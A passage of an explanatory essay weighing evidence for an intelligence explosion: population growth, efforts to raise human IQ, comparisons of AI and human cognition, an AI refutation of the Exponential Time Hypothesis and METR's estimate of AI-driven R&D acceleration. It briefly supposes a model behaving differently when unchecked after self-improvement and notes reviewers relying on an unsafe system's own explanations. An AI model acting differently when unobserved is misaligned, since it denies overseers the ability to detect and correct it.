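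He agrees with Chollet that recent scientific progress has been roughly linear, but blames bureaucracy, which he would not expect to hold back a single mind. He gives little evidence for this explanation. He has stronger evidence against Chollet's claim that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially in practice, because the world economy has done so for a long time.

### Tools that improve tools

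Vinding makes a more moderate case than Chollet. People have always used their best tools to make better ones, so machines that design machines would continue a familiar process. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam on Intel, whose engineers use software running on its chips to design faster ones. Even so, Intel's growth has slowed as the company has become larger. Even a million times as many programmers would soon have to wait for hardware and energy. Vinding therefore treats the question of whether intelligence can explode as a question about whether the economy can.

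He illustrates the limits by supposing that everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would be no faster and power stations no more efficient. People might improve them more quickly, but many machines already run at 15% to 40% of the maximum efficiency physics allows, so their efficiency could double fewer than three times.

These limits matter more for engines than for software, which can become far more efficient without any improvement in power stations. Vinding also points out that computing power has grown exponentially for decades while economic growth has been steady or slightly declining. But people were still doing part of the research during that time, so this is weak evidence about the effects of full automation.

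Hanson likewise expects improvement to come from the whole economy. In a debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that progress comes from many small innovations that spread between firms, so no single project is likely to leave the rest of the world far behind. But he still expects growth to speed up, as it did sharply with farming and then with industry. In his scenario of emulated workers, the economy doubles about every month. Even if no single project gets far ahead, civilisation as a whole could therefore change faster than governments could respond.

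### Intelligence and techne

In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology. A surveyor with a satellite receiver has much more techne than an equally intelligent surveyor in ancient Egypt. Human intelligence has changed little over historical time, but techne has improved greatly.

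Techne also varies much more between people than intelligence does, which is why Jebari and Lundborg expect a prolonged transition. If all humans fall within a narrow range, as Yudkowsky says they do in intelligence, a steadily improving machine might pass the least and most able in quick succession. If the range is wide, the machine will overtake people with few tools long before it overtakes a well-equipped expert. Jebari and Lundborg infer that human organisations could keep AI under control, and that researchers should work on how to do this rather than assume it is impossible.

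The distinction is useful because power over the world depends on techne. But a machine would take a long time to cross a wide range only if its progress did not accelerate too much, and whether it would is the point in dispute. An AI also wouldn't have to invent all its own tools. One with internet access could use existing software, hire people and order equipment, so its techne might rise much faster than humanity's did. Its access to tools, which people can restrict, would then matter as much as its intelligence.

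### The human population explosion

The nearest thing to a past intelligence explosion is the growth of the human population. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains it with two assumptions. The first is that each person is equally likely to invent something that everyone can use, so twice as many people make technology improve twice as fast. The second is that technology limits how many people the land can support, so better technology leads to more people. Together they imply hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate doubles whenever population doubles, even if human brains stay the same.

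The estimates fit this prediction well. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, by about 0.04% a year from then until the year 1, by 0.07% a year until 1600, and by about 2% a year in the 1960s. Across 37 periods going back a million years, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people.

Kremer also found a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several regions off from one another until about 1500. Larger regions started with more people, so they should have developed faster:

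| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island, near Tasmania | Under 0.01 | 0 |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Aztecs and Maya had cities and elaborate calendars, but Europe and Asia were further ahead. Mainland Australians had boomerangs and spear-throwers, which Tasmanians lacked, and Tasmanians had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology had nothing to do with land area, there would be a 1 in 24 chance of the four regions that still had people in 1500 falling in this order.

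Four regions are a small sample, and the largest also had more animals suited to farming. But people in all four had the same kind of brain, so the experiment is good evidence that population size and contact can produce very large differences in what people achieve.

The worldwide pattern is less certain. Most population figures from before modern censuses are rough estimates. Yakovenko's *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* finds that early growth was merely exponential, with population doubling about every 1,400 years, and that it sped up gradually and then again around 1700. Kremer's single feedback loop might still explain most of this, but so might a few separate changes such as the Industrial Revolution. And since population growth never went much above 2% a year, we can infer little from the record about how a loop would behave if it doubled its workforce every few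 months.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) extended the curve of population growth in *Doomsday* and calculated that population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. On that day, the world had a little over eight billion people. Growth had slowed after peaking in the 1960s.

Kremer argues that population can grow only so fast because people can have only so many children. Once technology improved faster than population could grow, incomes rose. People with higher incomes had fewer children, partly because their time was worth more and they invested more in education. The explosion ended because better technology no longer led to more people, though science and technology continued to advance.

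Alexander (2019) suggests in *1960* that AI might restore the missing step by turning money into researchers, as population growth once turned food into researchers. But a company might prefer to use its computers to serve paying customers, much as richer parents chose to spend their time and money on things other than having more children.

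## What attempts to raise human intelligence have achieved

The population explosion added people without improving their brains. On Econlib in 2013, Bryan Caplan doubted that minds could improve themselves at all, arguing that even clever adults who study intelligence do not get cleverer. "If they can't do it, who can?" he asked. He added that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off, so even creatures that could raise their own intelligence should expect smaller and smaller gains.

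One reader answered the second point by noting that human inventions often level off only after far surpassing anything in biology, as radar and spacecraft did. Critics disagreed about Caplan's first point. Some rejected it, arguing that people who learn how to study and use computers get better at reaching their goals even if their IQs stay the same. Others accepted it but replied that a machine, unlike a person, could rewrite its own code.

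The second reply is better, but anyone who gives it concedes that the concern rests largely on digital advantages. On this view, machines could undergo an intelligence explosion because they run as software, whatever their thoughts are like, and an emulation of Caplan would have the same advantage. This doesn't make the concern any smaller. The reply also doesn't show that a mind with access to its own workings would know how to improve them.

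The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar case in *The New Yorker* in March 2021. He considered the idea that someone with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise another person's IQ from 300 to 350, and saw no reason to think intelligence works that way. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a reply by a programmer, suggests a smaller step, from 300 to 301, repeated 50 times. Smaller steps are more plausible, but they add up to 50 points only if they don't shrink along the way, and nobody yet knows how to achieve the first one.

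Chiang also imagined an AI as capable as an average programmer, running a hundred times faster for a year. He compared it to a person locked in a room for a century with one programming assignment. The comparison leaves out that a company could run thousands of copies of the AI and let them read one another's work. Chiang might accept that, because he thinks, according to *Until Its Time Comes*, that recursive self-improvement happens in civilisation as a whole rather than in individuals. Chollet holds much the same view.

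The programmer's best argument is that developers can make an AI system more capable by giving it more computing power, without understanding what happens inside it, whereas nobody can give a person a second brain. This difference is real, but so far people have bought the extra computing power. Extra computing power becomes part of an intelligence explosion only when the AI's own work pays for more computers or makes better use of the ones it has.

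### A century of rising scores

People have raised human intelligence, or at least scores on tests of it, without altering anyone's genes. Average IQ scores rose through most of the twentieth century, a trend psychologists call the Flynn effect. *Pervasiveness of the IQ Rise* combined 960 samples of people who took the same vocabulary test between 1971 and 2007, and found an average gain of about 2.3 points a decade, or 8 points in total. IQ scores have since fallen in some countries, including Norway and Denmark.

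The rise in intelligence stopped in several rich countries that already had good schools and hospitals. A more intelligent population might run better schools and hospitals, which would make its children more intelligent still, but if that feedback were strong, the rise should have sped up.

One explanation is that much of the rise came from removing things that hold children back, such as poor nutrition and lead poisoning. A commenter on *New cause area*, a 2026 essay by the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, put the cost of removing lead at less than a dollar per IQ point. Benson-Tilsen replied that nobody can remove the same lead twice. Once a country has dealt with lead, its children are healthier, but their greater intelligence can't produce further gains by the same method.

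### Schooling and practice

The evidence that schooling raises IQ is better, because governments have often decided who gets more of it for reasons unrelated to ability. In 2018 the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 142 estimates from 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. The studies made three kinds of comparison, which *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* summarises:

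| Comparison | Gain per extra year |
|---|---|
| Children born just before or after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.23 points |
| People who had to stay at school longer and people who did not | 2.06 points |
| People with similar earlier scores but different amounts of higher education | 1.20 points |

Norway is a good example of the second kind. Between 1955 and 1972 its government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, starting in different areas at different times, in an order close to random. Researchers compared the scores of more than 100,000 men tested at 19 on entering military service. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports that they estimated a gain of 3.7 points for each extra year of school.

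The figure for higher education is the least reliable. IQ tests measure ability imperfectly, so of two people with the same earlier score, the one who goes to university may already have been slightly more able. Some of the gains may also be in specific skills the tests measure rather than in general ability.

Schooling involves a feedback loop. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease* used genetic differences as a natural experiment and found that more education raises intelligence and higher intelligence leads to more education. An extra 3.6 years of schooling (one standard deviation) raised intelligence by 0.57 standard deviations, or about 2.4 IQ points per year of schooling. The effect of intelligence on education was similar in size.

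If it was also 0.57, one extra IQ point would lead to enough extra schooling to add 0.57 × 0.57, or about a third of a point. That third would add a further tenth, and so on, for a total of about 1.5 points, including the first. In Yudkowsky's terms, about a third of each gain comes back on reinvestment, well below the threshold of one. The real loop is probably weaker, because most people go through school only once. Their children benefit from having educated parents but still have to learn to read from the beginning.

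Training adults directly has produced even less. In working-memory training, people practise tasks such as judging whether each letter in a series matches the one three places earlier. They get much better at these tasks and at similar ones, but the improvement mostly doesn't carry over to general intelligence, so there is little initial gain that could help produce further gains.

### Choosing among embryos

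Genetic methods could change how the brain develops. In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up thousands of small genetic effects. Parents who wanted a cleverer child could choose the embryo with the highest score.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2014 how much embryo selection could raise IQ. They assumed that the IQs of one couple's potential children have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), the best of ten embryos would then average 11.5 points above a randomly chosen one, assuming parents can tell which embryo is best.

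*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) simulated how much embryo selection could raise IQ. It used a real polygenic score, which explained only 4.3% of the variation in cognitive test results among 919 young Greek men. The study paired these men's genomes at random into 500 simulated couples and generated simulated children for each. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten simulated embryos raised IQ by about 3 points on average. Choosing from five, a typical number for one IVF cycle, raised it by about 2.5.

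More embryos add little, because when a couple already has a hundred, the next has only about a one in a hundred chance of being the best so far and would probably beat the previous best by very little. Karavani and colleagues calculate that 1,000 embryos would give only 1.7 times the gain from ten. (They used an approximate formula, and the exact figure for a normal distribution is about 2.1.) A score that explained four times as much of the variation would help more, but it would only double the gain, to about 6 points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* also gives 6 points as the most that ten embryos could offer with the best possible score of this type.

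Any particular family may also gain much less than the average. Karavani and colleagues checked their method on 28 real families with about ten grown children each, using height, which is easier to predict than IQ. Science News reported that the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family's average in five.

Parents can already buy such screening from the company Herasight. Most of its customers do not simply pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, for reasons discussed in *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview about the company's work. Doctors do not offer the screening as standard care, and professional societies have warned that it is not ready, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic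 embryo screening*, also from 2026, reports that the scores work less well within families than in the general population, which matters because parents would use them to choose between sibling embryos.

Even if every couple used embryo selection, a gain of 3 IQ points per 25-year generation would raise the average by only 1.2 points a decade, about half the rate at which vocabulary scores rose without it. The next generation of geneticists would be slightly more intelligent, but to improve the technique further they would mainly need more eggs and more genetic data, and 3 extra IQ points would do little to help them get either.

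### Selection without waiting for children

Shulman and Bostrom also described a much more powerful method, iterated embryo selection. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm within six months, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. Ten rounds would take about five years, compared with 250 years for ten ordinary generations.

MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) quotes an abstract predicting that ordinary embryo selection would have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, and that repeated selection could allow "very large changes" if it worked in humans. The main obstacle to repeated selection is making healthy human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Scientists would also need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them.

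Nobody gets smarter during those five years. Embryos cannot do research, and the same scientists use the same score in every round. The whole process is therefore one large step in the improvement loop, although it looks like an explosion with a short generation time. The next step cannot begin until the children grow up, and a commenter on *New cause area* estimated that a child born today would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher.

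### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce accepts that raising intelligence through successive generations of children would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, even if each generation designed a cleverer one. He expects an intelligence explosion to come from adults who edit the genes in their own bodies. They would begin with single genes and later change hundreds, grow new neurons, and enlarge their skulls to make room. Each change would help them work out the next. Pearce expects this "later this century".

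Editing adults' genes would remove the longest delay in the human loop, but Pearce's own example suggests that side effects might cause a new one. The neuroscientist Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but were also more sensitive to pain. Pearce imagines a person who makes the same change and then alters a second gene to dull the pain. The second change could have side effects too, and the number of possible interactions grows quickly with each gene changed.

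Pearce concedes that proper trials would take decades, because people live a long time and nearly everyone is genetically unique. He expects enthusiasts to go ahead without such trials. That would save time, but they might make each change before finding out whether the last one had worked, and a self-improvement loop depends on that information to keep producing improvements.

Pearce hopes that computers will predict the effects of each genetic change. They may, but the biological explosion would then depend on progress in AI. He also grants that people can copy, edit and test software far more easily than genes. An AI that could predict what a hundred genetic changes would do to a human brain could probably also do a good deal of AI research, which would produce results sooner than changing genes would.

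### Stronger methods and their limits

Benson-Tilsen is more specific about what might work. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a goal of many people seven standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to an IQ of 205 and would occur naturally about once in a trillion people. He wants them to solve the problems that make advanced AI dangerous, and he dismisses brain training, drugs and better sleep as far too weak. These are his main candidates:

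| Method | Possible gain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Editing genes in adult brains | At best 30 to 45 IQ points | Getting the edits into enough cells, and doing so after childhood learning is over |
| Giving an embryo many favourable gene variants | 50 points or more | Restoring the chemical marks on DNA that an embryo needs to develop normally |
| Linking brain areas or people with electrodes | Unknown | Implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and he thinks a large effect needs over a million |
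| Transplanting laboratory-grown neurons | Unknown | Risky surgery, and new neurons may not connect usefully |
| Whole brain emulation | No limit from skull size | Nobody understands the slower processes inside neurons |

He puts the limit for adults at 45 points because many of the genes that affect intelligence act while the brain is developing. If he is right, self-editing cannot sustain Pearce's open-ended loop, however quickly people learn to do it.

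Benson-Tilsen thinks embryos are the route most likely to succeed. Existing polygenic scores explain more than 12% of the variation in IQ, so the correlation between score and IQ is at least a third. Raising an embryo's score by ten standard deviations should therefore raise its expected IQ by more than three standard deviations, or about 50 points. The arithmetic is right, but no living person's score is anywhere near ten standard deviations above average. Nobody knows whether the small effects of individual genetic variants still add up at that extreme, or what else those variants would do.

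Algernon's law, as Benson-Tilsen calls it, is also a general reason to expect side effects. If a simple change could make people more intelligent without drawbacks, it would probably have evolved already. The law has exceptions. For example, a brain that used more energy might have caused our ancestors to starve, but most people today could easily eat enough to support it. People may also gladly accept trade-offs that evolution would have selected against, since it selects only for reproductive success.

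There is no evidence yet on whether a first success would make the next one larger. The embryo method takes variants that already exist in different people and combines them in one child. Once a child has most of the helpful ones, further gains need variants or brain designs that nobody has ever had, and testing each of those could mean waiting for a child to grow up. But the people looking for them would be far more capable than today's researchers, which might more than make up for the difficulty.

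Benson-Tilsen writes in *New cause area* that strong amplification could offer a way out of the danger in 40 years rather than 50. He answers the objection that advanced AI will arrive first by arguing that nobody should be more than 80% confident of it within 15 years, and that even if governments paused AI development, people would eventually need some way to end the pause safely. The second answer is stronger, because AI has advanced so quickly, including in mathematics, that it would be reckless to count on another 40 years.

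### What this implies for minds that are easier to modify

None of these attempts tested the kind of mind Caplan's critics meant, one that can examine its own design, change it and see what happens. The human record therefore can't show that such a mind would fail to improve itself, but it does give some idea of what the mind would need to do so.

Most importantly, for gains to compound, the ability that improves has to be the one that produced the improvement. Schooling made people better at tests without making teachers much better at teaching, and a higher IQ does not give anyone more eggs for embryo selection. AI is better placed to meet this condition because building it relies heavily on programming and mathematics, and AI has improved quickly at both.

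AI developers also find out sooner whether a change works. They can try it on a small model, measure the result within hours or days, and undo it if it did harm. A geneticist who wants to know how a new gene variant affects adult intelligence has to wait about twenty years, and cannot then remove the variant.

Algernon's law probably applies less to AI too. Evolution had millions of years to find easy improvements to the brain, while today's AI designs are only a few years old, so engineers have probably missed more easy improvements to AI. That advantage will shrink as they find them.

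Improving a software mind would still risk side effects like the pain in Tsien's mice. A developer who improves a model's research ability might also change how it behaves when nobody is checking. The developer could easily restore the earlier version, but only after noticing the problem.

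## Comparisons of AI systems with people

Developers can test and undo changes to an AI system whether or not it thinks like a person. Until recently nobody could measure how alike AI systems and people were, because no machine did enough of what people do. Language models can now take part in psychology experiments, sit tests and prove theorems, so researchers can compare their choices, scores and mistakes with people's.

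### Predicting what people choose

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) describes Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. Binz and colleagues further trained an existing language model on records of 160 experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than existing psychological models did. The extra training also brought the model's internal activity closer to human brain activity.

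We would expect both results if Centaur thought like a person, but neither shows that it does. Training rewarded the model for matching human choices, and there may be many ways to do this, including some that don't reproduce the mental processes behind them.

The match with brain activity has a similar weakness. Researchers usually measure it by checking how well the numbers inside a model predict brain recordings from people doing the same task. If the task is to choose between two slot machines, a brain and a model both have to track how well each machine has paid, so the internal state of one will help predict the state of the other. This would be true even if the brain kept a rough running average and the model reread the whole list of payouts before every choice.

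A case study by Binz and colleagues shows that two equally accurate predictors can be very different. In one experiment, people chose between two options on the basis of ratings. The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices, and turned its explanation into a simple mathematical model. They then revised this model to cover choices that only Centaur had predicted correctly. The final version was as accurate as Centaur, and people could understand it. Centaur is a network with billions of adjustable numbers. Unless it has learned something equivalent to the simple model, at least one of the two reaches its predictions in a different way from how people make their choices.

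To find out whether a model thinks as people do, researchers need situations in which different ways of thinking would produce different behaviour. Memory tasks are an obvious example, because people can hold only a few items in mind, while a language model can look back at everything in its input. A model may learn to imitate forgetting because the people in its training data forgot things, even though it can still access every item. Its behaviour would then resemble human behaviour only where its training data had led it to imitate people.

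### A general factor in test scores

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904 and proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called *g*, explained it. Factor analysis, a statistical method, can measure how much of the variation in scores a single number per person would account for.

Several researchers have applied this method to AI systems, treating each language model as if it were a person taking the tests. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected the scores of 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. Nineteen had results on the same five tests, which covered general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and advanced science. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) presents a larger analysis, and Krakauer cites an earlier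 one by Ilić and Gignac.

| Who took the tests | Number of tests | Variation that one factor explains | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in typical studies | Varies | 40% to 60% | Krakauer |
| 591 language models | 12 | 66% | Ilić and Gignac |
| 156 language models | 10 | 75% | *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* |
| 19 language models | 5 | 90% | Krakauer |

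Language models seem to have more general intelligence than people, in the sense that their scores on different tests rise and fall together more closely. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the average correlation between two tests in Ilić and Gignac's data was 0.73, where 1 is a perfect correlation. An analysis of 29 models from 2023 found a lower average of 0.56.

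But a statistical factor summarises a pattern without explaining it, as Krakauer emphasises. Psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about what explains the factor found in human test scores. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that each test might draw on many small, separate abilities, and that any two tests would correlate because they shared some of them.

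An even simpler explanation for a general factor in language models is that newer models are better at almost everything. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies similarly rise together because both increase with age. Suppose that five tests measured five unrelated abilities, and that a model's release date accounted for seven-eighths of the variation on each. The correlation between any two tests would be 0.875, and one factor would explain (1 + 4 × 0.875) / 5, or 90%, of the variation. Krakauer does find that models' general scores rise with their release dates. Companies also train their models on much of the same text and try to improve their results on well-known tests, which would also make the scores rise together.

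The factor may already be weakening. On a set of four tests, it explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Among the later models, a second factor seemed to separate searching for a solution from recalling knowledge. The 64% figure comes from only four models, so Krakauer treats it as tentative.

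Chalmers points out that an explosion in programming ability would spread to other abilities only if they were linked. If they share a mechanism, an AI system that made itself a better programmer would probably become better at science and persuasion too. If abilities have risen together only because developers trained each new model on everything at once, a system that worked only on its programming ability might improve little at anything else. The factor studies do not show which is true. Researchers could learn more by improving one ability in a single model and measuring how the others change.

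### Mistakes on easy questions

AI systems that prove famous theorems still get questions wrong that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each made up of an original and three variants that need the same skill, and each model answered every question six times.

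On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right. Kelly and colleagues also measured consistency by calculating how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models did this for 86% of the groups on average. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, did so for 92%, and the weakest of the 18 models did so for 19%.

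People might not do any better. Four people answered each original question without calculators or other aids, usually in about a minute. On the questions kept for the final test, 90.8% of their answers were right. This figure is slightly inflated because Kelly and colleagues had removed every question that fewer than three of the four answered correctly. They did not test people on the variants or ask them the same question repeatedly. Someone who was right 90.8% of the time, always gave the same answer to the same question, and made mistakes independently on the four questions in a group would get everything right in about 68% of groups. The exam is therefore weak evidence that people are more reliable than the best models.

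The study by Kelly and colleagues is much better evidence that people and models find different things difficult. It compared accuracy by type of question, using the 315 candidate questions for people and the original questions in the final test for models. People did worst on mathematics and on following exact procedures (76%) and best on pictures (84%). Models showed the reverse pattern, with 98% on mathematics and procedures and 83% on pictures. Across 19 narrower types, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest types for people and the hardest for models.

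Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. In 31% of wrong answers the model misjudged a position, direction or path, and in 23% it miscounted. Many of these answers were nearly right, such as a count that was off by one.

The exam exaggerates how often models fail, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of seven models had got wrong during development. *HumanSightBench* (2026) avoids much of this problem by choosing questions that people find easy and then testing models on them. Its 2,876 questions about pictures fall into seven categories, from reading text to following moving objects. Models again showed consistent weaknesses, so their ability really is uneven, and in a different way from people's.

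These failures don't show a difference in kind between the models and people, because the models generally have the skill but don't apply it reliably. In the exam, when one of the 12 best models failed in a group of four similar questions, it usually failed only one and got the other three right every time. For example, a model that miscounts overlapping keys in one picture can generally count them in three very similar ones.

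More thinking time does surprisingly little to reduce AI models' visual errors. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for less time, its consistency score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematics and procedures but by only 3 on pictures. Ordinary improvements to the models do reduce these errors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was consistently right on 31% of the picture groups, its successor Fable 5.2 on 62%, and GPT-6.2 Astra on 90%. Because results improved so much from one version to the next, the errors probably come from shortcomings of particular designs rather than a basic difference between human and machine minds.

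People also make different mistakes. Someone who is colour-blind will misread charts that others find easy, and may still understand the physics of colour better than any of them. A pattern of errors mostly reflects how a mind takes in information and what it has practised. Human eyes and brains evolved to pick out objects in a cluttered scene, while language models learned from enormous amounts of text, including a lot of mathematics and code.

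The model and the people made some similar mistakes. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of an altered puzzle without noticing the change, or accepted a false statement in the question. Three of the four people asked about an event that never happened did much the same, and named a real treaty.

For an intelligence explosion, which tasks AI systems are weak at matters more than whether people share those weaknesses. An AI system that misreads pictures can still write software, and the models are strongest at the logical and mathematical tasks on which AI research depends. Inconsistency is a more serious obstacle, because a system that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 50 steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time. Developers can reduce that problem by testing the work after each step, wherever results come quickly enough.

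### Whether people can follow what machines discover

If Deutsch is right that every general mind can think the same thoughts, people should be able to understand any discovery a machine makes, given enough time. Easy questions cannot test this because people already know the answers. A better test is whether people can understand a machine's discovery that they had failed to make themselves.

An AI system's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is a good example. The hypothesis is about a puzzle called 3-SAT, which Xu Yue (2026), in *China Science Daily*, explains with a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The problem is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, and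 a few hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Clever methods avoid trying every setting, but until 2026 the time they needed still grew exponentially with the number of switches, *n*. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this was unavoidable. They hypothesized that any method must take at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles, for some fixed number *c* above zero. Researchers then used this hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard too.

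OpenAI's system found a method that breaks this limit. The method takes roughly 2 to the power of *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*) steps, ignoring constants and smaller factors, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed *c*. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

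The method has no practical use. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the better of OpenAI's two algorithms tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches or rules, far more than any computer could store. So the discovery is valuable almost entirely for what people can learn from it.

Researchers learned quickly from OpenAI's result. OpenAI sent it to outside experts before publishing it. According to Xu, Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable. The experts, led by Ryan Williams of MIT, wrote a clearer one. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October, and by 28 October Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. They simplified the argument by accepting a less efficient algorithm that was still fast enough to refute the hypothesis.

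Within a month, Siggy (2026), a blogger with a doctorate in physics, had outlined the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass then posted an elementary proof of only 18 pages. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Mazor and Pass described the main ideas as their own, but said they had used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and try out approaches.

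This supports Deutsch's view. Nobody had found the refutation in 27 years, yet specialists understood it within days of seeing it. People can evidently understand some ideas that they would have taken much longer to think of, so a machine could make more discoveries than we do without having thoughts we can't understand.

The example was a favourable one, though, because people had posed the problem and invented the concepts it uses, and the AI system had learned its mathematics from human writing. Its proofs of other results also build on human work. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes an AI proof of a theorem that he had left open in 2016. The proof starts where his own paper stopped and uses further techniques to overcome the limits of his strategy. He expected to need some time to digest them. An AI system that developed its own concepts over many generations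 might be much harder to follow.

A researcher whose open problem an AI system solved complained in *Even more on AI and math* that the proof gave little intuition and introduced a lot of notation. It read as if its author had kept going long after most mathematicians would have judged the approach too complicated and looked for a simpler one. A system that does not tire has less reason to look for a simpler approach, so its proof may be hard to follow because the system kept going, not because the proof contains an idea people cannot understand.

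Proofs written by people can be just as hard to understand. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student in 1985 on a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad. He checked every step, but when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had nothing to say. He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague found a different proof. He gave up on fully understanding some other famous theorems, even after hearing their authors explain them. People can therefore also check another person's proof without understanding it, though a better explanation sometimes helps them understand.

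Many mathematicians see closing that gap as the purpose of their work. Collas (2026) quotes William Thurston as saying that "what we are producing is human understanding". Terence Tao said that mathematicians should be more aware of all their goals, not only those that computers can efficiently achieve (Simons Foundation, 2026, *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math's Biggest Conference*). In September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

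Their complaint is partly about speed. OpenAI released 712 mathematical papers on 6 October. If one group of experts needed a month to understand each paper, they would need 59 years to understand them all. Many groups could share the work, but each paper needs experts in its field, and the next batch might arrive before they had finished. Even if every result were within human reach, as Deutsch would expect, people as a whole could fall further behind. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems could likewise build on a new design before anyone had understood the last one.

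AI systems can also help people catch up. Fortnow recommends asking one for help when a step in a proof makes no sense, and Mazor and Pass did something similar. This is fairly safe in mathematics, since the reader can check the explanation and a program like Lean can check the proof. Someone trying to work out whether a new AI design is safe has no such program, and might have to rely on explanations from the system whose safety is in doubt.

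## Records of AI systems helping to build AI systems

AI companies already use their systems to help build the next ones, so there are now records of this improvement loop. An older forecast, Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, expected the loop to run on familiar kinds of research. A leading company would go from a few hundred researchers to more than 100,000 times as many by adding AI systems, which would soon work at ten times human speed. They would make as much progress on AI algorithms in a year as people had been making in ten. The forecast required "no sci-fi", because the AI researchers only had to speed up an existing trend. Alternatively, the loop could depend on ways of thinking that people do not share.

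### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed record is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method and results.

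Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI progress by combining scores on many tests into one number. That number rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, so a year's progress at the newer rate would have taken about two years at the older one.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
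| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |
| Values that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 times |

METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because the company tunes its models to the tests less than its competitors do. All the figures are for well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely they track real-world ability. They therefore do not settle Salvaggio's doubt about how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other abilities.

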